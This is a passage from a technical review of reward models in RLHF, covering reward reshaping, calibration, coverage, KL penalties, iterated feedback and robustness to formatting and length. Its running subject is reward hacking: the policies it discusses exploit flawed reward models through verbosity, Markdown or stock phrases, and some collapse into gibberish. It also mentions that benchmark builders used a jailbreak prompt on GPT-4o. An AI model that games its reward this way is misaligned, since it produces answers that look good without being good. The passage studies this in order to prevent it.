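With a reference score of 0, the steady policy ranks higher under both curves. An answer that scores 4 already beats the reference 98% of the time, so a score of 10 can barely improve on that, while a score of 0 wins only half the time. With a reference score of 10, the policy that sometimes reaches 10 ranks higher again.

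Preference data doesn't show which of these verdicts is right. If annotators compared the two policies' answers directly, they would prefer the variable policy 50.8% of the time, which is the sigmoid value for a reference of 4 and close to a tie. A developer who fears bad answers should still choose the steady policy, but that choice depends on how much harm bad answers do, which Bradley-Terry scores don't measure.

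### Reshaping the scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid from an explicit goal. They call an answer good if annotators would prefer it to the reference answer, and they want the trained policy to be

π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to one

This raises the probability of each answer according to its chance of being good. Training with a reward u leads to the policy π₀(y|x) · exp(u / β), also rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The two distributions are equal if u is log P(good | x, y), which under Bradley-Terry is log σ(r − r_ref).

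The transformation matters most for answers that are already good. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, while training on log-sigmoid scores multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that a person would hardly notice the difference between these answers, and that a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably either.

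They tested the method on Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, training PaLM-2-XXS, a small language model, with PPO at a range of KL penalties. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on the prompt, estimated from 64 samples. For harmlessness, it was a canned refusal. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting policy, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. Policies trained on it also used lists and advice to see a professional less often, both of which the raw reward encouraged. Unlike the prompted language model, the larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the one used in training, so it may have shared some of its biases.

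Centring alone made no difference, as one would expect of a constant that cancels. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw reward.

Reshaping also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum. The sum of the log-sigmoids is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, which is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, so the balanced answer gets 1.8 times the weight at β = 1. The product equals the chance of beating the reference on both only if the two judgements are independent for a given answer. Summing reshaped rewards can reorder answers and so change which one best-of-N picks, whereas reshaping a single reward cannot.

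In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead proposed Preference as Reward (PAR), which is the plain sigmoid averaged over reference answers sampled from the starting policy. PAR never exceeds 1, which should help PPO's critic, because very large rewards are hard to predict and bad predictions distort the advantages.

The log-sigmoid and sigmoid curves flatten in the same way above the reference score but differ below it. For an answer 4 points below the reference, one more point of raw score adds nearly a full point to the transformed reward under the log-sigmoid, but only about 0.03 under the sigmoid. Training with the log-sigmoid therefore still pushes the policy to improve very bad answers, while training with the sigmoid barely does.

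Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model with about 70% accuracy. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's responses with the starting policy's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates below correct for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 899 |
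| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Raw score, standardised | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid of centred score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Raw score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of centred score (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the raw reward destroyed the policy. When asked for slides on chip design, it produced a meaningless string of aerospace and technology words. The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse but did not improve on the starting policy, which fits poorly with the earlier results of Wang and colleagues. Fu and colleagues compared the methods at only one KL penalty, 0.005, which is very weak. Their log-sigmoid also used the 85th percentile as its reference, so most answers probably started on the steep part of the curve, where the log-sigmoid hardly differs from the raw score.

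The shape of the curve may also matter less than the ranking suggests. Squeezing scores between 0 and 1 makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, and Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty on the raw reward from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped. Linear rescaling, which keeps the proportions between margins, came within four points of PAR. However, its win rate declined in a second pass through the data while PAR's stayed high, which is evidence in favour of the curve.

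Further runs used Anthropic's helpfulness data and four starting models, with GPT-5-nano as judge. Under PPO with raw rewards, Gemma2-2B's win rate fell, and Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. PAR prevented both problems. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without PAR. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic to destabilise and whose normalisation stretches flattened margins out again. Llama's win rate under GRPO fell from 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR, while Qwen finished slightly higher with raw scores, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is to give developers longer to stop training before the policy deteriorates.

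### Calibration during and before training

Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predicted win rate for the policy with the win rate measured using DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the prediction reached about 80%, then the relationship weakened. A prediction of 80% corresponds to a margin of only 1.4 over the reference answer, well below the margins at which the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid become flat. A reward model can evidently be well calibrated on answers the policy writes early in training and badly calibrated on later ones.

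Before training, a developer can measure calibration only on existing outputs, and there is little evidence that doing so helps. Gehrmann calls for reward model evaluations that account for calibration. But when Wen and colleagues measured calibration error on five responses per prompt, its Spearman correlation with their measure of policy regret was 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. The correlations for accuracy on the same responses reached 0.66 and 0.67. For best-of-N, the policy from the best-calibrated reward model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.36, compared with 0.31 for a random pick among the nine proxies.

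The experiment was a weak test of whether margins matter, so these results don't show that they are unimportant. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring output whatever the margin, so calibration error could predict its results only by reflecting some other fault in the reward model. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, and without one the best policy depends only on which output scores highest, although margins still affect how quickly training reaches that policy.

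The way Wen and colleagues measured calibration also penalised some good reward models. They trained the proxies on partly flipped labels, then compared the predicted probabilities with the ground-truth model's ranking. If a quarter of otherwise perfect labels are flipped at random, a reward model that fits them exactly gives the better output in each pair a 75% chance of winning, a margin of 1.1. It orders every pair correctly but has a calibration error of 25 percentage points, because the ground-truth model always prefers the better output.

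Another of their measures, the Pearson correlation between proxy and ground-truth scores on each prompt, gives a result that is harder to explain away. This correlation depends on the relative size of the gaps between scores but not on their overall scale, so uniformly shrunken margins don't lower it. It predicted the PPO results at 0.685 and the best-of-N results at 0.663. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, predicted them at 0.680 and 0.664. In this experiment, then, the spacing of the scores added almost no predictive power beyond their order. But the random label noise in the proxies' training data probably shrank their margins fairly evenly, so reward models that exaggerate one quality and understate another would be a better test of whether spacing matters.

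Good calibration on a test set can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a reward model predicts an 80% chance that annotators will agree with its preference on both code and essay pairs, but they agree 100% of the time on code and 60% on essays. If the test set contains equal numbers of both, the model looks perfectly calibrated at 80%. A policy trained on essays would still receive margins more than three times as large as the 60% agreement rate implies.

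### Whether to match annotators' disagreement

Even a perfectly calibrated margin measures only how often annotators agree, and they may disagree for different reasons. If everyone finds two answers nearly equal and each annotator chooses the first 60% of the time, the calibrated margin is 0.41. If instead 60% of annotators strongly prefer the first answer and 40% strongly prefer the second, with each group choosing its favourite 98% of the time, the margin is 0.39. The policy receives almost the same signal in both cases, although choosing the wrong answer matters little in the first and leaves many people dissatisfied in the second.

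*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this loss of information to the model's origin in chess ratings, where a player's performance varies around a score. RLHF usually keeps the score and drops the variation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) restores some of the variation by giving each answer a probability distribution over quality levels. Under certain assumptions, the probability that one answer is preferred to another is then σ(μ / s), where μ is the average difference in quality and s reflects the spread. Bradley-Terry is a special case. Thies and colleagues also describe work by Halpern and colleagues that trains several reward functions together so that the share scoring an answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Such a group can represent the two camps in the example, but a developer who wants to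 train one policy still has to decide how to weigh the camps.

Annotator agreement is also a poor measure of how much a difference matters. Suppose two answers differ only in an obvious typo, and 98% of annotators prefer the clean one. Two other answers differ only in a serious medical error that few annotators notice, and 55% prefer the correct one. The calibrated margins are 3.9 and 0.2, so the policy gains about 19 times as much reward for fixing the typo as for fixing the medical error. A better reward would measure how much worse the rejected answer is, but pairwise choices contain that information only if more annotators notice the more serious faults.

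One remedy is to collect judgements of how strong each preference is and use them in a *margin loss*, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m), which gets close to zero only once the preferred answer y⁺ outscores y⁻ by more than about m. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes adapting the margin using judgements of which of two preferences is stronger. A larger m for pairs that matter more would give the policy a stronger incentive to get them right, but it would make the reward model less well calibrated. If annotators split 75 to 25 on a pair and m is 1 whichever answer wins, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.8, which under Bradley-Terry would mean a preference rate of 86%. A developer who then uses the log-sigmoid can no longer read σ(r − r_ref) as the chance that an answer is good.

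## Coverage: whether the reward model knows the outputs it will score

*Coverage* is how well a reward model's training data represent the outputs that the policy produces during its own training. Developers usually measure a reward model's test error on outputs from the same source as its training data. Reinforcement learning changes which outputs the policy produces, so the test error gradually stops reflecting the errors that affect policy training. Fu and colleagues' reward model, for example, predicted win rates well early in policy training and less well later.

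### From test error to error under the policy

Let D(y|x) be the probability of output y in the reward model's data for prompt x, and let e(y) be the error in its score, the proxy reward minus the ground-truth reward. The *density ratio*

w(y) = π(y|x) / D(y|x)

compares how often the policy writes y with how often the data contain it. As long as the data give some probability to everything the policy writes, the ratio converts an average over the data into an average over the policy's outputs:

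average of |e| under the policy = sum over y of D(y|x) · w(y) · |e(y)|

The right-hand side is the average of a product, w times |e|, under the data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the square root of the two average squares multiplied together, so

average of |e| under the policy ≤ √( average of w² under the data · average of e² under the data )

The first factor depends only on the policy and the data, and it grows as the policy moves away from the data. The second factor is the ordinary mean squared error on the data.

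Suppose the mean squared error is 0.01 and all of it comes from a rare kind of output that makes up 0.5% of the data. The squared error on those outputs averages 0.01 / 0.005 = 2, so if the errors are equal in size, each is about 1.41. If the policy then writes this kind of output half the time, and the errors on each kind of output stay the same, the mean squared error rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1.

| | Rare outputs | All other outputs |
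|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Share of the policy's outputs | 50% | 50% |
| Density ratio | 100 | 0.503 |
| Size of the error | 1.41 | 0 |

The average absolute error is 0.007 on the data and 0.707 under the policy, a hundred times larger. The mean squared ratio is 0.005 · 100² + 0.995 · 0.503² = 50.25, so the bound is √(50.25 · 0.01) = 0.709, just above the actual error under the policy. A test set of 1,000 outputs would contain about five of the rare outputs.

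*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses the same inequality to bound how far the proxy objective can differ from the true one. The KL penalty appears in both objectives and cancels, leaving only the reward model's error. The paper also splits the density ratio into a part for prompts and a part for outputs. A reward model can therefore have poor coverage because its training data contain the wrong prompts, as Malik and colleagues suspected of the reward models trained only on Skywork's data.

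The bound can be too pessimistic because it also counts per-prompt constants, which cancel in training, so it makes sense to centre the scores within each prompt before computing the error.

### Low error and a bad policy

A reward model with low test error can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose it overscores a group of terrible outputs by M, enough to rank them above all others, and scores everything else perfectly. If the group makes up a share ε of the data, the mean squared error is ε · M², which approaches zero as the group gets rarer. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises this reward still produces only terrible outputs. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret* (Fluri et al., 2025) makes a similar claim about training error.

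More data of the same kind may not help either. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly. With unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's outputs, it converges to the best approximation for those outputs, which is generally not the best one for what the policy writes later. They illustrate this by using a tiny neural network as the reward model in a two-dimensional problem whose true reward has many peaks. The policy's true reward rose at first, then fell as the policy moved to places where the network was inaccurate. A flexible enough reward model would avoid this problem, but only if it had data on every kind of output.

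Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a related result. They assume that each output has a known list of features φ and that its true reward is the dot product of φ with unknown weights θ. In a language model, the features would be the activations just before the last layer. Fitting θ to Bradley-Terry comparisons brings it closer to the true weights as the data grow, but Zhu and colleagues measure closeness with the matrix

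Σ = average of Δφ · Δφᵀ over the compared pairs

where Δφ is the difference between two outputs' features. If the compared outputs hardly ever differ in some feature, a large error in that feature's weight barely counts, although a policy can exploit it. In one problem with four possible outputs, always choosing the output with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. With a fixed share of comparisons for every output, more data would eventually correct the scores, so the result must depend on outputs that the data hardly cover.

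Their remedy is *pessimism*. Instead of using one estimate of θ, the developer considers every θ that fits the comparisons reasonably well, and values each policy at the lowest reward that any of them gives it. This is the same as taking the policy's estimated reward and subtracting a penalty proportional to

√( uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u )

where u is the policy's average features minus those of a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. (A small constant added to Σ ensures that it has an inverse.) Suppose compared outputs typically differ by 1 in one feature and by 0.01 in another, independently. Moving by 1 in the second feature then costs 100 times as much as moving by 1 in the first.

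In the four-output problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The general guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy's outputs well, because the penalty keeps the policy away from unfamiliar alternatives. But the theory assumes that features are fixed, and a neural reward model's features change as it trains. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping the policy close to its starting point as a practical substitute, and see their theory as a reason to do this.

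### What a KL penalty guarantees

The error bound depends on the density ratio, whereas the KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. In the worked example, if the reward model's data came from the starting policy, the KL divergence is only 1.96 even though the average error has grown a hundredfold.

A small enough KL divergence does give some protection. If no error is larger than M, Pinsker's inequality implies that

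average of |e| under the policy ≤ average of |e| under the data + M · √(KL / 2)

The average error can rise by at most 0.1M at a KL divergence of 0.02, but it can rise by M at a divergence of 2, so the guarantee provides no useful limit there.

A KL penalty also doesn't set a limit in advance on how far the policy diverges, because a high enough proxy reward can outweigh the penalty for any divergence. By the earlier formula for the best policy, a reward margin of about 7 offsets odds of a million to one when β is 0.5. When β is 0.1, overscoring a bad output by 1.4 is enough. The penalty gives more protection against rarer outputs, but the overscoring needed to overcome it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity.

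*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the ratio itself. The chi-squared divergence is the mean squared ratio minus 1. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to outputs that make up one ten-billionth of the data. Its KL divergence is only about 0.17, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million, so even a weak chi-squared penalty would prevent the move. That may be stricter than necessary, because the move affects only 1% of the policy's outputs.

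Unlike policy-gradient training, best-of-N limits how much more likely an output can become. Picking the best of N samples can make an output at most N times as likely as before, so the mean squared ratio is at most N. With N = 16 and a mean squared error of 0.01 on the starting policy's outputs, the average absolute error on the chosen outputs can't exceed 0.4.

### Reweighting old comparisons

If new labels are too expensive, developers can give more weight to old comparisons whose outputs most resemble the current policy's. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with each comparison's loss multiplied by the density ratios of its two outputs. In theory, this corrects for changes in the policy without new samples or labels.

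Reweighting can't add information missing from the data, and in practice the weights become extremely uneven. Statisticians often estimate the effective size of a weighted sample by dividing the number of examples by the mean squared weight. In the worked example, the mean squared weight for single outputs is 50.25, so 10,000 of them would be about as useful as 200 unweighted ones. A comparison's weight is the product of two ratios, so if the two outputs are drawn independently, the mean squared weight is 50.25² and 10,000 comparisons would be about as useful as four unweighted ones.

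Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. A comparison that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the new policy than under the old one still keeps about 90% of its weight. They train the policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model with these weights, and continue training from the current policy, measuring the KL penalty from that policy instead of the original one. A strong public reward model simulates the ground truth. The table shows how often this model preferred the trained policy's answers to the dataset's reference answers.

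| Task and policy | Original reward model only | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia-1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average over several runs. The gains on summaries are large, but much of the improvement may come from the change to the KL penalty. In a separate comparison on Pythia-1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the penalty's reference policy raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. That comparison also lacks a reward model retrained with equal weights, so we can't tell how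 much the reweighting itself contributed. It could be little, since the weights are so close to equal.

### Collecting new comparisons

The direct remedy is to sample from the current policy, have annotators compare its outputs, and retrain the reward model. Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiment showed that on-policy pairs make a reward model more accurate on the policy's outputs, at least at the start of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests the effect of repeating this process.

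One study trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy over four rounds, using proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters and a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's outputs on 1,000 instructions. The KL penalty was very weak, at 0.0001, so the policy could move far from its starting point. In the first round, the ground-truth reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances in the runs that restarted each round from the original fine-tuned policy.

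Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But pooling also gives the reward model up to four times as much data, which would reduce overoptimisation anyway. Runs that used only the newest comparisons are clearer evidence for coverage, because their reward models also prevented the collapse and were trained on no more data than the first one. A constant-sized sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest data alone. Old comparisons probably stay useful because a policy that restarts from its original state has to produce its earlier kinds of output again as it trains.

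The starting policy also mattered. Policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model each round were the most reliable. Those that continued from the previous round's policy couldn't recover once they had overoptimised, even with a new reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied. When a policy writes much the same answer every time, there is little difference for annotators to compare or for training to reinforce.

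The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the proxy's scores drifted away from the ground truth at high KL divergences. New comparisons cover the outputs of the policy that produced them, and the next round of training changes that policy. All the models were very small, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

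New comparisons help most when the policy already writes some good outputs. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) gives a reason to expect that it will if training uses a KL penalty of strength β. If the reward model's error never exceeds e, apart from a constant, then the ideal policy is, on average over its own outputs, at most exp(2e / β) times as likely to write them as the trained policy is. This bound grows quickly as β falls, but a policy trained with a strong enough penalty will produce some of the outputs annotators need to see, even if its reward model was imperfect.

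### Telling the best outputs apart

Once the policy writes mostly good answers, a reward model that can only separate good answers from bad ones has little left to teach.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse where on the quality scale errors do most harm. They rank the starting policy's outputs from 0 to 1 by true quality, with every level equally common. A faulty proxy rearranges these scores without changing their overall distribution. The best policy under a KL penalty then has the same KL divergence whatever the rearrangement, but its true quality is

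(integral from 0 to 1 of q(s) · e^(s/β) ds) / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(s) is the true quality of outputs with proxy score s. The exponential gives the most weight to outputs with high proxy scores, and increasingly so as β falls.

A reward model that reverses the order of the better half of the outputs orders 75% of random pairs correctly, and so does one that reverses the worse half. The formula gives the following win rates for the trained policy against the starting policy.

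| β | KL divergence | Perfect reward model | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58.2% | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 63.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 51.0% |

With weak optimisation, the two faulty reward models are almost equally good teachers. With strong optimisation, errors on the worse half of outputs stop mattering, while errors on the better half cancel nearly all the gain. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy on pairs of good and middling outputs best predicted PPO results.

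The theory assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so equally good answers always get equal scores. A reward model that scores longer answers higher breaks this assumption, and it may give a bad answer from the lower half a high score because of its length. The formula also describes only where training ends, and a reward model that can't rank poor answers could still slow the policy's progress before then.

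Excellent outputs are hard to collect because the starting policy rarely produces them. Finding one in its top 0.1% takes about 1,000 samples on average. A stronger language model can produce them more easily, but a reward model trained on its answers may learn to recognise the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 answers from other models to an equal number of on-policy ones didn't help a Bradley-Terry reward model guide the policy, though they note that others have succeeded with much larger datasets.

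Zhang and colleagues used rubrics instead, since explicit criteria can leave out style. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong answers and added criteria that told them apart. For one medical question, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version of the rubrics. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, judged by GPT-4.1. The accuracy columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of stronger answers from Qwen3-8B and pairs of weaker ones from the base model.

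| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Accuracy, stronger pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from a great model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

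(Ties count as errors, so an accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.)

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair supports the theory best. The reward model trained on the great pair was less accurate on weak answers but more accurate on strong ones, and it produced the better policy. However, the varied pairs produced the best policy although their accuracy on strong answers was slightly lower than that of the four great pairs without that variety, so accuracy on this sample of strong answers doesn't fully explain how good the policy is.

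In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics improved early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the varied rubrics declined later. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates don't show whether people would agree. Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics based on expert judgement, also rose, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones.

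### Measuring coverage

The most direct measure of coverage is the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs at several points in training. Accuracy on the starting policy's outputs alone can't reveal a problem that appears later. A developer saves checkpoints, samples pairs of outputs from each one, collects new judgements and checks how many pairs the reward model orders correctly. If accuracy drops from one checkpoint to the next, the policy may have moved beyond the outputs the reward model's training data covers, or its outputs may have become harder to tell apart. With 500 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so detecting small drops takes more labels.

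When tasks have an answer key, developers can check the reward for every sample. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this while training Qwen3-1.7B, with a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Over 25,600 samples in 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the policy showed no sign of exploiting the judge. But overestimates and underestimates on individual samples can cancel out in the average, and 100 steps is a short run.

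Density ratios can be calculated without labels, because a language model can calculate the probability of any output. However, developers need the probabilities under the model that produced the training data, and public preference datasets often mix answers from many sources. The ratios also exaggerate harmless changes. If the policy becomes 5% more likely to choose each token of a 200-token answer, the answer's ratio is about 17,000, even if the policy has only become more confident in its usual wording. Averages of the ratios therefore depend on a few extreme samples. Some training programs clip the logarithms of the ratios to keep them stable, but Tang and colleagues show that the resulting error doesn't disappear with more samples.

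Distance in the reward model's internal features avoids some of these problems, since two phrasings of the same answer should have similar features. A developer can take the activations before the last layer, compute Σ from the training comparisons, and calculate √(Δφᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δφ) for pairs of the policy's outputs. A large value means the two outputs differ in ways that the training pairs rarely did. Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting labels for these pairs. But this distance misses differences that the reward model's features don't capture. If a correct proof and a subtly wrong one have almost the same activations, the distance will be small even though the reward model can't tell them apart.

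*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends that developers track the distribution of scores during training and look for outputs that get unusually high rewards but only weak support from independent checks. These outputs are good candidates for the next round of human comparisons because the policy is already learning to produce more of them.

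## Smoothness and robustness: how scores respond to small and irrelevant changes

A reward model can misjudge an output even when its training data contain many similar ones, because its scores may depend on the wrong details. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a public reward model with eight billion parameters scores three answers about Schrödinger's cat.

| Answer | Score |
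|---|---|
| A correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence with a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The factual error lowers the score by 0.01 points, and the closing phrase raises it by 0.19. Training a policy on these scores therefore rewards adding such phrases much more than getting the physics right.

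### Two definitions

*Smoothness* limits how far a score can move when an output changes slightly. A reward model is smooth with constant L if, for any two outputs to the same prompt,

|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| ≤ L · d(y, y′)

where d(y, y′) is the distance between the outputs, such as the number of token edits that turn one into the other. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. A smaller L means a smoother reward model, but dividing every score by ten also divides L by ten, so L has to be judged against the usual spread of the scores.

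*Robustness* concerns changes that are irrelevant to quality. A reward model is robust to a change, such as paraphrasing, if

r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻) exactly when r(x̃, ỹ⁺) > r(x̃, ỹ⁻)

where the tildes mark the changed versions. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, test reward models with this definition. They compare rankings because few changes leave quality exactly as it was. Quotation marks around an answer make its style slightly worse, so a lower score may be fair. If both answers get them, though, the order should stay the same.

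### A wrong digit and a paraphrase

Suppose a proof contains the line 7 × 8 = 56. Changing 56 to 57 edits one token but invalidates the proof, so the score should fall sharply. Paraphrasing the whole proof might edit 60 tokens and should not change the score.

With L = 0.05, the wrong digit can lower the score by at most 0.05 points, while the paraphrase can change it by up to 3. The score should change sharply for the wrong digit and stay the same for the paraphrase, but this limit allows the paraphrase the larger change. To allow a drop of 3 points for one token, L must be at least 3. The paraphrase could then change the score by up to 180 points, so the limit no longer rules anything out.

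A very smooth reward model also separates the policy's outputs poorly. Reward variance is half the average squared margin, so it can be at most L²/2 times the average squared distance between two outputs, where L is the most the score can change per unit of distance. If a policy's answers to a prompt differ by at most five tokens and L is 0.05 per token, the standard deviation of their scores can't exceed about 0.18, even if a wrong digit makes some of them incorrect.

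A reward model whose scores jump with small changes in wording will reward some phrasings over others that are equally good. Suppose 16 samples are equally good paraphrases of one another, but their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 because of wording. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest will be about 0.9 above the average. Best-of-16 will select that output, and policy gradient will reinforce it. If the same kind of wording raises scores across prompts, the policy will learn to use it.

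The conflict disappears if distance reflects meaning instead of spelling. A conventional reward model takes the activations h(x, y) of its last layer and computes their dot product with a weight vector u, so

|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| ≤ ‖u‖ · ‖h(x, y) − h(x, y′)‖

The score is therefore always smooth in the activations. It handles the proof well only if, along the direction u, the activations for the two paraphrases are close together and those for the correct and incorrect proofs are far apart.

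### A test with edited outputs

To test both properties, a developer can edit samples from the policy, making some edits that should preserve quality, such as paraphrasing or changing the layout, and others that should damage it, such as changing a digit or deleting a step. The developer then records how far each edit moves the score, in standard deviations of the scores on that prompt, and how often edits reverse a ranking. Harmless edits should move scores little and reverse few rankings, while damaging edits should clearly lower scores. Dividing each score change by the number of edited tokens also gives a lower bound on L.

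A robustness test that edits both answers in a pair can miss a bias that editing only one can reveal. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to any answer in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. Two plain answers score 3 and 1. If both are put in Markdown, they score 6 and 4, so the ranking doesn't change and the model passes the test. If only the worse answer is in Markdown, it wins by 4 to 3. A policy usually produces some formatted and some plain answers, so training would push it towards Markdown.

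Counting how many rankings the edits reverse is more informative than comparing accuracy before and after the edits. If an edit turns 10 of 100 rankings from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points even though 18 rankings have changed.

### Length and formatting

RM-Bench changes the style of each answer separately. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model. In the chat category, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, and human annotators checked the results.

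Each answer is written in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown), so each prompt gives nine comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer. *Normal* accuracy is measured on pairs in the same style, *easy* accuracy on pairs where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and *hard* accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer does.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
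|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork's model had the highest average accuracy of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than guessing on hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate than the correct one. It chose the correct answer in only 28.4% of hard pairs in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern and apparently favours plainer answers. These results date from 2024, and newer reward models may do better.

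Hard accuracy also depends on what counts as irrelevant. In the chat category, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens, while the wrong answers with Markdown average 489. Some people might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one mistake to a single correct sentence. That preference is harder to defend in mathematics, where the answer itself is wrong.

Some reward models score correctness and verbosity separately, which should make it easier to ignore length. Liu and colleagues checked this with Nemotron-340B-Reward. Its correctness scores clearly separated good and bad answers only in the safety category, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped, so removing verbosity from the score would not help much there.

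Reward models can also respond to cues more specific than length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

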